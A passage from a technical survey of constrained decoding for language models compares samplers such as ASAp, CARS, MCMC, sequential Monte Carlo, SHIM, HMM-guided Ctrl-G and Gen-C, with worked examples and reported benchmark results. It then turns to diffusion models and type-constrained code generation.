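A sampler can reduce this waste by recording which beginnings did not lead to valid outputs. Adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), a 2024 method for grammar-aligned decoding, adds such a record to masking. It first assumes that every allowed token has a future validity of 1. After each output, it lowers its estimates along the path to account for the tokens that the grammar blocked.

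In the five-bit example, once ASAp has generated 00000, it correctly estimates that a string starting with 0 has a future validity of 1/16, and all later outputs have the right probabilities. But the first output is still 00000 with probability 1/2. If the first output starts with 1 instead, ASAp's estimate for 0 doesn't change, and the second output has the same bias. The method therefore approaches the target distribution only in the limit.

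For realistic grammars, ASAp can take thousands of outputs to converge. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues drew 100 SQLite test scripts with ASAp and found them further from the target distribution than scripts from plain masking. Özgü and colleagues also stopped at 100 outputs and found the same on 11 of 14 grammars for expressions about binary numbers.

Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, combine the memory with rejection sampling. Their method, CARS, works as follows:

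1. Draw an output from the model without a mask, but with the probability of all known dead ends removed.
2. At every position of this output, ask the grammar engine which tokens it would have blocked, and add them to the record of dead ends.
3. Return the output if it is valid. If not, draw again.

Suppose the first draw is 01101. CARS discards it and records that no valid string starts with 01. This removes 1/4 of the model's probability, so the chance that the next draw is valid rises from 17/32 (53%) to 17/24 (71%). If the next draw is 00000, CARS returns it and also records that no valid string starts with 001, 0001 or 00001, so every later draw is valid.

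Unlike ASAp, CARS returns 00000 with probability 1/17 from the first output. It removes only invalid strings and rescales the rest by the same factor, so the valid strings always keep their relative probabilities. Parys and colleagues prove this and also show that the chance of a valid draw never falls as the record grows. Their proof does not limit how long a single output may take.

CARS rules out invalid beginnings fastest when the grammar is strict. In a program-synthesis task, Llama 3.1 8B put 27.7% of its first-token probability on `(set`, which the grammar doesn't allow there. A single query to the grammar engine removed all but one of the 128,256 possible first tokens. CARS does poorly when errors have little in common. For example, if a constraint requires a particular token at position 20, each failed draw rules out only one of an enormous number of 19-token beginnings.

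Melcer and colleagues describe ASAp differently, as a sampler that draws again after an error, which makes it exact. They propose a compromise called AprAD, which goes back a random number of tokens after an error and continues from there, keeping most of the text. They tested the three methods on strings of three letters, with A, B and C equally likely. Each cell gives the KL divergence from the target, then the number of model calls per token of output.

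| Valid strings | ASAp (redrawing) | Masking | AprAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC and all 18 strings starting with B or C | 0.001 / 1.23 | 0.384 / 1.11 | 0.154 / 1.21 |
| AAA, AAB, ABA and BAA only | 0.000 / 3.64 | 0.177 / 1.67 | 0.052 / 2.14 |

AprAD removes more than half of the distortion in both cases, but it is not guaranteed to reach the target. In the experiment with forbidden vowels, AprAD wrote a readable paragraph about the history of AI without the letter "a". ASAp had to start over at each error and produced only a title, "History of Intelligence", before it used up its 2,000 model calls.

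### Markov chain Monte Carlo

The sampler of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, which repeatedly rewrites part of a valid output, belongs to a family called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It accepts a change from output w to output w′ with probability

min(1, [p(w′) × q(w | w′)] / [p(w) × q(w′ | w)])

Here q(w′ | w) is the probability of proposing w′ when the current output is w. The formula uses only ratios of the model's probabilities, so the unknown Z cancels.

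The simplest variant proposes a completely new masked output each time. In the five-bit example, all strings have the same p, but masking proposes 00000 sixteen times as often as any other string, so the sampler always accepts a change away from 00000 and accepts a change to it one time in 16. The probability that it holds 00000 starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 after one round, 0.07 after five and 0.059 after ten, which matches 1/17 to three decimals.

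The sampler converges quickly here because masking gives every valid string at least 17/32 of its target probability. If masking almost never produces a string that has high probability under the target distribution, the sampler may take a very long time to find it, and its output won't show that the string is missing.

On program-synthesis and parsing tasks, ten rounds of this variant reduced the measured KL divergence about fivefold compared with masking. Variants that kept part of the old output roughly halved it. These factors are approximate because Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues measured divergence from the unrestricted model, which adds the same unknown constant to every method's score.

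They also used the outputs as starting points for fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running a program on many mutated inputs. In SQLite, the fuzzer reached 28.3% of the code's branches when it started from masked scripts, 29.9% from ASAp scripts and 33.7% from the best MCMC scripts. Of the three MCMC variants, the one with the highest coverage was the furthest from the target distribution, although the differences were small. Closeness to the target is therefore only a rough guide to how useful test scripts will be.

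### Weighted samples and sequential Monte Carlo

A sampler can also keep the masked outputs and correct their proportions afterward. At each step, masking divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by their total. The product of these totals is the output's weight, and weighting by it undoes the division. In the five-bit example, the total is 1/2 at each of four steps for 00000, so its weight is 1/16, while every string that starts with 1 has a weight of 1. The sampler draws several outputs and returns one with probability proportional to its weight.

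With two draws, this returns 00000 with probability 0.28, and with ten draws 0.07. The result approaches 1/17 as the number of draws grows.

Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights while the outputs are still incomplete. It extends several outputs in parallel and periodically drops those with low weights and copies those with high ones, so more computation goes to the promising ones. This helps only if the weights fall early. In the refund example, the weight of a 25-dollar call falls from 1 to 0.01 at the closing brace, when almost nothing is left to write.

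The weights require the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step. Computing it exactly means testing the whole vocabulary, which is slow if the constraint is an arbitrary program with no fast engine. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tests only the tokens it draws. If a token is invalid, the method removes it and draws another. The accepted token has exactly the distribution that masking would give, so this part of the method makes masking faster but doesn't correct the distortion.

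To estimate the total, they repeat the drawing once more, without putting back the rejected tokens, and compute

estimated total = (1 − probability of the tokens rejected in the first round) / (1 + number of rejections in both rounds)

Suppose the sampler first draws a token for 250 with probability 0.5, rejects it and then accepts 80. If the second round accepts its first token, the estimate is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. Individual estimates can be far off, but their average equals the true total, which is enough for sequential Monte Carlo to approach the target as the number of parallel texts grows.

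Lipkin and colleagues found that the method usually tests two or three tokens per step. On a pattern-matching task, it took 0.13 seconds per output, compared with 6.91 seconds for full masking. The comparison used a general pattern checker written in Python, so it is weak evidence of a speedup for formats that llguidance or XGrammar can handle in well under a millisecond per token.

Adding the weights, with five parallel texts, raised the share of valid JSON documents from 78.1% to 90.3% and the time per document from 3.8 to 10.5 seconds. Part of this gain in validity came from avoiding outputs with violations that the checker detected only after the text was complete. On pattern matching, where the checker was exact, the weights did not change accuracy.

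### Costs on the same tasks

Parys and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the MCMC sampler, ran most of these methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how many outputs each method had to generate to get 100 different valid molecules, written as text, and to get one valid database query.

| Method | Do valid outputs follow the target? | 100 molecules | One query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | exactly | 793 | 2.06 |
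| Adaptive rejection (records only the failed beginning) | exactly | 220 | 1.39 |
| CARS | exactly | 183 | 1.11 |
| Masking | in general no | 100 | 1.00 |
| MCMC, 10 rounds | in the limit | 1,000 | 10 |
| Adaptive weighted rejection with sequential Monte Carlo, 10 texts | in the limit | 1,000 | 10 |

On these tasks, CARS is exact and needs much less computation than the methods that only approach the target distribution. Its queries gave the right answer slightly more often than queries generated with masking (57.8% versus 52.5%). The advantage depends on the model producing valid outputs reasonably often.

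For XML test files, CARS needed 440 attempts to collect 100 valid ones, while neither older rejection method collected 100 in 2,000 attempts. For SQLite scripts with the grammar in the prompt, CARS didn't reach 100 within the limit on any of the models. In such cases, MCMC and sequential Monte Carlo need a predictable amount of computation, but the error that remains in their results is unknown.

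### Estimating future validity from the parser

All of these samplers repeat much of their work for every new request. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small estimator once for each grammar to predict whether the finished output will be valid. Their system, SHIM, has the model write 1,000 outputs without a mask and runs each through the parser. For every token, it records the parser's state, the progress within the current word or symbol, and whether the finished output was valid. A logistic regression or a small neural network learns to predict validity from the state and the next token. During generation, SHIM multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction.

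In the five-bit example, about 500 of the 1,000 outputs would start with 0, and about 31 of those would be valid, so even a simple count would come close to the true value of 1/16.

The averages below come from the 14 grammars for binary-number expressions, with Mistral 7B as the model.

| Method | Mean KL divergence from the target | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, 100 outputs | 0.351 | 16.62 |
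| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

SHIM removes more than three quarters of the measured distortion and runs about as fast as masking. The version that uses only the next token does much worse, so most of the useful information is in the parser's state. In a pilot test, CARS took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as SHIM to return its first valid output, and MCMC took 2.4 to 20 times as long per output.

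The evidence from four database queries is weaker. The logistic regression was closer to the target than masking on three of them, but farther from it on the only one that joined two tables. Two texts with the same parser state can have very different chances of ending in valid output, and SHIM can't distinguish them. The mask still guarantees valid output, but not that SHIM's proportions are close to the target.

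SHIM also needs valid examples to learn from. If 0.4% of a model's outputs are valid, as with Llama's SQLite scripts, 1,000 outputs contain about four valid examples. Fitting takes up to five minutes per grammar, so SHIM suits a fixed refund format better than a service where the tools change with every request.

### Speculative decoding keeps the bias

Many servers speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. A rule for accepting and replacing tokens ensures that the output has exactly the large model's distribution. This guarantee does not imply that adding a mask gives exactly the target distribution.

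*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* proves that the rule gives the masked distribution instead, because it reproduces whatever next-token probabilities it receives, and these are masked. In 33 combinations of models and constraints, the outputs were within 0.007 of the masked distribution in total variation distance, even where that distribution was far from the target.

The rule works equally well with corrected probabilities. For JSON formats small enough to list every valid output, using the exact future validity brought speculative decoding to within 0.0052 of the target. For larger formats, the paper proposes a quick estimate that looks one token ahead. It finds which tokens the grammar would allow after each candidate and adds up the probabilities the model gives those tokens now. In a test on balanced brackets, the estimate reduced the distance to the target from 0.418 to 0.359,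 while an exact calculation reduced it to 0.014. On some JSON formats, the estimate made the distortion worse because one token can completely change what the model would write next.

### Training the model under the mask

The decoder has less to correct if the model learns to avoid output beginnings that cause problems. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains the model by reinforcement learning on its own masked outputs, without using any correct answers.

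For each input, the model samples three outputs under the mask. A fourth comes from beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable one. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output in two ways. The direct reward is the average log probability of the output's tokens given the input. The reverse reward is the average log probability of the input's tokens given the output, which is low if the output leaves out information from the input. Training raises the probability of outputs that score better than the others in their group, and another term keeps the model close to the original.

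The frozen copy must score outputs without the mask. A 25-dollar refund has a probability of 0.5 with the mask but 0.005 without it, so the direct reward penalizes it. With masked probabilities, the refund would score among the best outputs.

Tuccio and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama on translating English into written signs of American Sign Language, assigning research abstracts to fields, and extracting names from news text. They scored the translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference, and the other two tasks by F1. Greedy decoding takes the most probable allowed token at each step.

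| Model and method | Signs | Fields | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, greedy | 0.342 | 0.384 | 0.435 |
| 1B, beam search | 0.390 | 0.385 | 0.590 |
| 1B, GrammarRL, then greedy | 0.570 | 0.394 | 0.578 |
| 3B, greedy | 0.628 | 0.442 | 0.681 |
| 3B, beam search | 0.663 | 0.457 | 0.819 |
| 3B, GrammarRL, then greedy | 0.686 | 0.492 | 0.812 |
| 8B, greedy | 0.611 | 0.478 | 0.752 |
| 8B, beam search | 0.632 | 0.512 | 0.857 |
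| 8B, GrammarRL, then greedy | 0.754 | 0.560 | 0.787 |

Training improved greedy decoding in all nine cases, by 9.8 points on average. Training also beat beam search on signs and fields but not on names, where the gap was widest for the largest model. Both rewards were necessary for consistent gains. With the reverse reward alone, the 8B model's score for names fell from 0.752 before training to 0.597.

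The 1B model also did better on signs than sampling methods that generated ten times as much text. It scored 0.554, compared with 0.302 for a method that used importance weights to correct masking and 0.236 for sequential Monte Carlo. On fields, the importance-weighting method scored higher than GrammarRL, with 0.442 against 0.400.

These scores measure the quality of single answers. GrammarRL is designed to shift probability toward high-reward outputs, not to match the target distribution, so it would be a poor choice for generating varied test scripts. It also trains the model for one grammar, and Tuccio and colleagues note that changing the grammar requires retraining.

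## Guiding generation with a tractable probabilistic model

For each new grammar, GrammarRL needs new training and SHIM needs a new estimator. An alternative is to train one simple model of the language model's text and use it to compute future validity for each new constraint. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach, called GeLaTo, for keywords. Its successor, Ctrl-G, extended it in 2024 to any constraint written as a finite automaton.

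### Distilling a hidden Markov model

The simple model is a hidden Markov model (HMM) with h hidden states. At each position in the text, it picks a state with probabilities that depend only on the previous state, then picks a token with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Given the current state, the earlier text therefore adds no information about what will follow.

Developers train the HMM on a large number of texts that the language model generates without any constraint. They adjust the HMM's probabilities to make these texts as likely as possible, which is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence between the two models. GeLaTo's HMM for GPT-2 had 4,096 hidden states. Ctrl-G's HMM for TULU2-7B, a chat model built on Llama 2, had 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters, and was trained on 5 million texts.

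All texts have the same length n because shorter ones are padded with end tokens. The HMM is built to produce only end tokens after an end token, so it covers all texts of up to n tokens. It is trained without any constraint, so the shop could use the same HMM for a 100-dollar cap today and a 50-dollar cap tomorrow.

### The recursion over pairs of states

Let Bₜ(z, s) be the probability that the finished text is valid if, after t tokens, the HMM is in hidden state z and the constraint's automaton is in state s. At the end this is simple, since the automaton has either accepted the text or not:

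Bₙ(z, s) = 1 if s is an accepting state, and 0 otherwise

Earlier values follow from later ones, by averaging over the HMM's next hidden state z′ and next token v:

Bₜ(z, s) = Σ (over z′) p(z′ | z) × Σ (over v) p(v | z′) × Bₜ₊₁(z′, the state that v leads to from s)

Ctrl-G fills in this table once, from the last position back to the first, before it generates anything. During generation it keeps track of how likely each hidden state is given the text so far. The HMM's estimate of future validity is then

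g(text so far) = Σ (over z) p(z | text so far) × Bₜ(z, s)

Ctrl-G multiplies the language model's probability for each candidate token by the value of g after that token, then rescales the products to sum to one.

Many tokens lead from one automaton state to the same next state, so the algorithm treats them as a single edge and adds up their probabilities. With m edges, h² pairs of hidden states and n positions, it takes O(nmh²) time. The time grows linearly with output length and automaton size, but doubling the number of hidden states quadruples it. For an automaton with 900 edges and an HMM with 32,768 hidden states, mh² is about 10¹² for each position.

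### A worked example

Suppose a text has three tokens and the token b must appear at least once. The automaton needs two states, "b has appeared" and "no b yet". Let the HMM have a single hidden state and give b a probability of 0.1 at every step. The recursion then gives:

| Tokens written | B if b has appeared | B if no b yet |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |

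The language model gives b a probability of 0.2 at every step. At the first step, b gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and all other tokens together get 0.8 × 0.19 = 0.152. After rescaling, b has a probability of 0.2 / 0.352 = 0.57. If the first token is not b, b gets 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.71 at the second step, and if the second token is not b either, b gets 1 at the third.

Masking would leave b at 0.2 for the first two steps, since a valid text is still possible without it, and force it at the third. The table compares where the first b appears:

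| First b | Target | Masking | HMM guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| first token | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| second token | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| third token | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Guidance puts b too early because the HMM underestimates how often the language model will write b later. The guided distribution has a total variation distance of 0.16 from the target, compared with 0.38 for masking. Guidance would match the target exactly if the HMM gave b the correct probability of 0.2.

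Zhang and colleagues showed the same effect in ordinary text by requiring a sentence to end with "in the park". The Guidance library, which only masks disallowed tokens, attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment, while Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

### Exact validity from an approximate model

The HMM's estimates can be far off without making any output invalid. If a token leaves no continuation that satisfies the constraint, g is a sum over no texts, so it is zero whatever probabilities the HMM assigns, and the sampler never chooses that token. After the last token, g is 1 for a valid text and 0 for an invalid one.

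The sampler also never runs out of tokens. A positive g is an average of the values after each possible next token, so at least one of them must be positive too. The language model gives every token some probability, so the product for that token is above zero. (As with masking, any cut to the most likely tokens has to come afterward.)

The guarantee requires the HMM to give zero probability only to completions that are impossible. If the training texts never contained a euro sign and the HMM gave it probability zero, the sampler could be unable to generate any valid text that needs one. Keeping all the HMM's token and transition probabilities slightly above zero, except where the rule about end tokens requires zeros, avoids this. Because every text has length n, the guarantee includes finishing within the token limit.

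The proportions among valid outputs can still be wrong. If g were the true probability that the finished text will be valid, its value after each token would cancel against the rescaling at the next step. In the example, g is 0.19 after a first token other than b, but the next step divides by 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The leftover factor of 0.19 / 0.28 distorts the result, and longer texts can gain one such factor at every token.

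Even a rough estimate can remove most of the distortion that masking causes. In the earlier refund example, masking led to a 25-dollar refund half the time, when the target was 1%. If the HMM's estimate of the probability that the output will be valid after `25` were twice the true value, the rate would be 2%.

A prompt that already states the constraint causes a different error. The multiplication rule assumes that, given the text so far, satisfying the constraint is independent of fluency. Zhang and colleagues note that this assumption fails for a model trained to use keywords from its prompt. Suppose the prompt raises the language model's probability of b to 0.4 at every step, while the HMM still assumes 0.1. The correct probability of b at the first step is then 0.51, but guidance gives 0.78 because both models have raised its probability.

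For such models GeLaTo uses a weighted geometric mean instead:

p(token) ∝ p_HMM(token | text so far, valid)ʷ × p_LM(token | text so far)¹⁻ʷ

A token that the constraint rules out still has probability zero. Developers have to tune the weight w. GeLaTo used 0.3 and got similar results for values from 0.1 to 0.8.

### Results on keywords and story editing

The first tests used CommonGen, a benchmark in which a model receives three to five words, such as "car", "snow" and "drive", and must write a natural sentence containing all of them in any form. With a version of GPT-2 not trained to use keywords, GeLaTo had a BLEU score of 29.0 and Ctrl-G 31.5, and every sentence contained all the words. A search method called A*esque scored 28.6. FUDGE, which trains a neural classifier to estimate future validity, included all the words in only 47.0% of its sentences, even with a GPT-2 trained on the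 task.

GeLaTo's score rose as its HMM imitated GPT-2 more closely, and reached 34.1 when GPT-2 was also trained to use keywords from the prompt. Human raters saw less difference between the methods, giving this version of GeLaTo an overall rating of 2.60 and NADO, another classifier method, 2.54.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a human evaluation of Ctrl-G on story editing, using 800 passages. The systems had to continue a story or fill a gap in it. In most cases they also had to include given phrases, keep to a word count of at most 32, or both. When filling a gap, TULU2 was given only the text before it. The text after the gap was part of the constraint, so only the HMM could guide generation toward a passage that fit. Raters who didn't know the constraints scored quality from 1 to 5, and an output counted as satisfactory if it met the constraints and scored above 3.

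| System | Continuing: quality | Valid | Satisfactory | Filling a gap: quality | Valid | Satisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2, trained for gaps | 3.83 | 23% | 21% | 2.71 | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.38 | 43% | 43% | 2.27 | 29% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 4.40 | 57% | 56% | 3.44 | 36% | 24% |
| TULU2 with Ctrl-G | 4.08 | 100% | 92% | 3.67 | 100% | 79% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations than Ctrl-G, whose advantage on that task comes entirely from validity. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because each system wrote 128 candidates and kept the most probable one, whether or not it was valid. A short program that counted words and searched for the phrases would probably have found a valid candidate among GPT-4's 128 in most cases. The result for filling gaps is more impressive, since a 7-billion-parameter model also matched or exceeded GPT-4 on quality.

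### Masks that respect the token limit

A shop that mainly needs valid refund calls may not need the full HMM. Dang and colleagues run the same recursion with yes or no in place of probabilities. An entry is "yes" if some sequence of tokens leads from that automaton state to an accepting state in exactly the number of positions that remain. Their method, called globally constrained decoding, uses these entries to compute the mask described earlier, which always leaves enough room for the output to finish. If the shop allows nested lists, every bracket takes one token, and the model has written `[[[80` with three tokens left, an ordinary mask permits a comma, while this mask permits only a closing bracket.

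Their second version restores the probabilities by multiplying the automaton with an HMM. They use this product inside sequential Monte Carlo, which reweights the texts to move the resulting proportions toward the target. The HMM then affects how many parallel texts the sampler needs, but not the distribution it approaches as that number grows.

The experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 function-calling requests and 500 questions that it had to answer with an SQL query. Outputs could have at most 128 tokens.

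| Measure | Ordinary mask | Mask with token limit | With HMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid JSON calls, 16 texts | 95.4% | 100% | 100% |
| correct SQL, 1 text | 59.8% | 59.0% | 56.2% |
| correct SQL, 4 texts | 65.4% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| correct SQL, 8 texts | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.1% |

With 16 parallel texts, the HMM version got 71.6% of the JSON calls right, compared with 69.7% for the ordinary mask. With only four texts, the HMM version still got 70.5% right. It also needed fewer texts than the ordinary mask to reach the same BLEU score on keyword sentences from CommonGen.

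The HMM itself adds little. With a single text it made the SQL queries worse, because one text gives the reweighting nothing to choose from. With eight texts it was 0.1 points ahead of the simpler mask, which is less than one query in 500. It is also much slower. Generation took 1.69 milliseconds per token without a constraint, 1.86 with the token-limit mask, and 5.26 to 17.30 with an HMM, depending on its size. For the shop, the token-limit mask guarantees a finished call and adds about 10% to generation time.

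### Repairing complete samples with a circuit

An HMM is one way to make the calculation tractable. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, use another, the local distribution around a sample that they had developed for the pseudo-semantic loss. Their method, Gen-C, leaves the model's weights alone and works as follows:

1. Draw a complete output x from the model without a mask.
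2. Compute the local distribution around x.
3. Use a circuit for the constraint to draw a valid output y from this local distribution.
4. Repeat this several times, give each y a weight, and return one with probability proportional to its weight.

The weight corrects for the detour through x. With p̃(y | x) for the probability of y in the local distribution around x, it is

w = [p(y) × p̃(x | y)] / [p(x) × p̃(y | x, valid)]

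The denominator is the probability of drawing x and turning it into y. Multiplying this probability by the weight leaves the numerator, which sums to p(y) over all possible x. As the number of samples grows, the proportions of valid outputs therefore approach the model's.

The two-field refund model from the section on language models shows why the weights matter. Under the target distribution, its output should be "no refund, returned" 67% of the time and "refund, returned" 17% of the time. Steps 1 to 3 alone produce these outputs 35% and 33% of the time. Drawing only one sample leaves these proportions unchanged, because a sample's weight matters only relative to the weights of other samples.

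Validity, by contrast, is guaranteed for any number of samples, because step 3 can draw only valid outputs. The constraint can also be a general circuit, which for some constraints is exponentially smaller than any deterministic automaton. But step 2 takes as much computation as it did in training.

On the Warcraft maps, Gen-C raised the share of optimal routes from 62.0% to 78.1% and made every route valid, a much larger gain than training with the pseudo-semantic loss gave the same kind of network. In a test with Llama 3 8B, Ahmed and colleagues prohibited a list of offensive words. Toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation 38.3% of the time without a constraint, 32.4% when a mask blocked the words, and 28.0% with Gen-C. A mask acts only when the model is about to write an offensive word, whereas Gen-C takes whole texts into account and can also change the words leading up to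 it.

They also report that Llama 3 8B with Gen-C solved every Sudoku in the test, while GPT-4o mini solved 40.9% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 31.0%. We can learn little about the language models from this comparison, because each puzzle has exactly one solution and the circuit therefore allows Llama only one output.

### Diffusion language models

Some newer language models, called diffusion language models, predict all the tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. They start with a row of blanks and predict a token for each, then keep some of the predictions, turn the others back into blanks, and predict again until no blanks are left. At each step the tokens are drawn independently, so checking each position separately is not enough to guarantee a valid output. Suppose the output has to be a two-character number, and the model gives "1" and "." a probability of 0.5 each at both positions.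 Each character is acceptable in either position, since "1." and ".1" are valid numbers, but a quarter of the samples will be "..", which is not a number.

*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) takes advantage of this independence. Independent predictions can be combined with an automaton as easily as an HMM can, so the backward recursion can use the model's own probabilities instead of a distilled approximation. In the example, this method gives "11", "1." and ".1" a probability of 1/3 each.

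At each step, the method samples exactly from the model's independent predictions, restricted to valid outputs. Rescaling at every step distorts the proportions, as it does in masking, so the finished texts are not exact samples from the model's overall distribution restricted to valid texts. They are still guaranteed to be valid, because every step draws a complete valid text and any part of it that the model keeps can still lead to a valid result.

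A plain recursion processes the positions one at a time at every step, which increased the running time by 114%. Dang and Ermon instead combine neighboring positions in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. A text of 256 tokens takes 8 rounds of larger calculations that a GPU can do in parallel, and the increase in running time fell to 4%.

The table shows results for Dream-7B, an open diffusion model, first when it chooses the most likely tokens and then when it samples at random.

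| Task | Valid, no constraint | Correct, no constraint | Correct, constraint | Sampling: correct, no constraint | Sampling: correct, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| function calls, JSON | 86.7% | 63.9% | 71.5% | 22.3% | 69.0% |
| function calls, Python | 36.0% | 22.4% | 69.7% | 2.8% | 67.8% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 38.0% | 36.4% | 92.4% | 4.7% | 91.9% |
| arithmetic puzzles | 53.6% | 53.6% | 100% | 35.2% | 100% |
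| SQL queries | 72.2% | 52.7% | 53.0% | 15.5% | 52.1% |
| math problems | 80.2% | 39.9% | 40.2% | 15.0% | 38.0% |

The gain depends on why the outputs were invalid. In the Python format, the model often chose the right function but wrote the call incorrectly, and the constraint corrected these mistakes. In SQL, more than a quarter of the queries were invalid without the constraint, but making them valid raised the share of correct answers by only 0.3 points. The arithmetic puzzles are a special case because their automaton accepts only correct calculations that reach the required number. The Sudoku automaton enforces only the layout and the given digits, so the model still had to find the solution.

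With the constraint, Dream's score for Python calls came close to that of Llama 3.1 8B (70.8%), a left-to-right model of similar size, but remained well below that of Qwen3-8B (80.1%).

### When the automaton grows too large

All these methods except Gen-C need an automaton small enough to store, and even simple conditions can require a very large deterministic one. Dang and colleagues give the example of a function with parameters x₁ to xₙ and y₁ to yₙ, where a call must include at least one complete pair. When the automaton reaches the first y, its state must record which of the x parameters it has read. With 20 pairs, there are more than a million possible combinations.

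A nondeterministic automaton can have several moves for the same token, and accepts a string if at least one path succeeds. It can follow a separate path for each pair and check only that pair's two parameters, so its size grows linearly with the number of pairs. For the SQL constraint, the nondeterministic version had 31,858 token-level states, while the deterministic one didn't fit in memory.

The drawback of a nondeterministic automaton is that it can accept one output along several paths, and the recursion then counts that output several times. Sequential Monte Carlo and the algorithm for diffusion models still return only valid outputs with such automata, but sequential Monte Carlo has to correct the extra weight afterward, and the diffusion algorithm leaves it in. Counting each output only once is #P-complete, even when all outputs are equally likely.

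*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) approximates the correct count. Its method works backward from the end, randomly sampling valid endings for each pair of automaton state and hidden state. If an ending has several successful paths, the method counts it once, along the path that comes first in a fixed order. Under mild assumptions, the method computes a result within a chosen margin of error in polynomial time. This error is measured against exact guidance by the same HMM, so the margin doesn't cover the gap between the HMM and the language model.

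Nested structures need a stack, and a finite automaton can imitate one only by having a separate state for every possible stack. With two kinds of brackets and exactly 20 of them open, there are already about a million. Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026), in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, avoid listing them. The parser has to remove the top entry of the stack before it can reach the ones below, so the calculation splits into two parts:

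P(empty the stack in r tokens) = Σ (over u) P(remove the top entry in u tokens) × P(empty the rest in r − u tokens)

The full formula also sums over the parser's state and the HMM's hidden state when the top entry is removed. A table for single entries can then handle stacks of any height in polynomial time. But this table is large because it needs a value for every pair of hidden states at the start and end of each stretch. An HMM with 4,096 hidden states has about 17 million such pairs for each stack symbol and length.

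### Distillation cost and long outputs

Distilling an HMM takes little compute compared with training a language model. Dang and colleagues needed about 2 hours on one H100 GPU to generate 2 million texts and between 0.2 and 3 hours to train the HMM. But every new language model needs its own HMM, and developers often train it on texts of the kind they expect. The HMM for story editing was trained on story continuations, and the one for SQL on other questions from the same benchmark. The shop would have to collect samples of its model's refund calls, and might have to repeat the work when it updates the model.

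Long texts are a problem for accuracy more than for speed. The HMM's work per token stays constant as the text grows, while the language model's increases, so the HMM's share of the time shrinks. But the HMM carries information forward only through its hidden state. With 32,768 states, it can carry at most 15 bits about the text so far, and a four-digit order number such as 4417 takes up about 13 of them.

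The automaton separately tracks exactly what the constraint requires, so validity is unaffected. But the estimate of which valid continuations are likely gets worse, because it may depend on something the customer wrote several paragraphs earlier. The experiments with HMMs described here used short texts, with at most 32 tokens for the keyword sentences, 32 words for the story passages and 128 tokens for function calls and SQL. They don't show how well an HMM can guide a report or a long program.

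## Constraints on types, facts and meaning

Many rules involve things a grammar can't express, such as whether a program uses its variables correctly or whether a customer has returned the goods. Masking can enforce such a rule if there is a test for whether an unfinished text can be completed into a valid output.

### Testing unfinished text

For a grammar, this test is easy. The parser's stack lists what still has to come, such as two closing brackets and a brace, and the parser can complete each entry without looking back at the text. As long as every symbol in the grammar can produce some string, any text that the parser has not yet rejected can be completed into a valid one.

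Type systems are harder to enforce. A type is a kind of value, such as a number or a string, and a compiler rejects a program that uses a value of the wrong type. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) point out that ordinary type checkers can't test partial programs because they are built to check complete ones. Where the program needs a number, a type checker would reject `1 + myString`, even though the model may be about to add `.length`, which would make the expression a number. A test for partial programs has to search for an ending that gives the right type.

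Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *ChopChop* that, for rules about what a program does, no algorithm can always decide whether a partial output has a valid ending, even when a computer can check every finished program. For example, suppose a valid output is a program followed by a number n, where the program stops within n steps. A checker can test a finished output by running the program for n steps. But if the model has written only the program, a valid ending exists exactly when the program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. A length limit makes the question decidable in principle, but it usually leaves far too many endings to try.

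Developers therefore use approximations. In an example from Nagy and colleagues, a model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After `1+2`, the token `+` would complete the number 2, which is even, so no valid ending would remain. The token `2` is allowed because the text could become `1+221`. Their system, ChopChop, builds a finite description of all programs that start with the current text. The developer writes functions that remove the programs that break the rule, and the system checks whether any are left. These functions may be inexact. Removing too few programs can leave the model with no valid ending, and removing too many makes the constraint too strict.

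Another option is to restrict the programming language until the test becomes manageable. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) does this for scripts that add new mechanics to a video game while it runs, when no programmer is available to fix errors. The scripts are written in sLua, a simplified version of Lua in which programs state types explicitly. Li, Rahili and Zhao prove that, with further limits on the language and on the functions a script may call, every generated script runs without errors and stops. The proof doesn't cover whether the new mechanic does what the game's designer intended.

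### Type-constrained decoding

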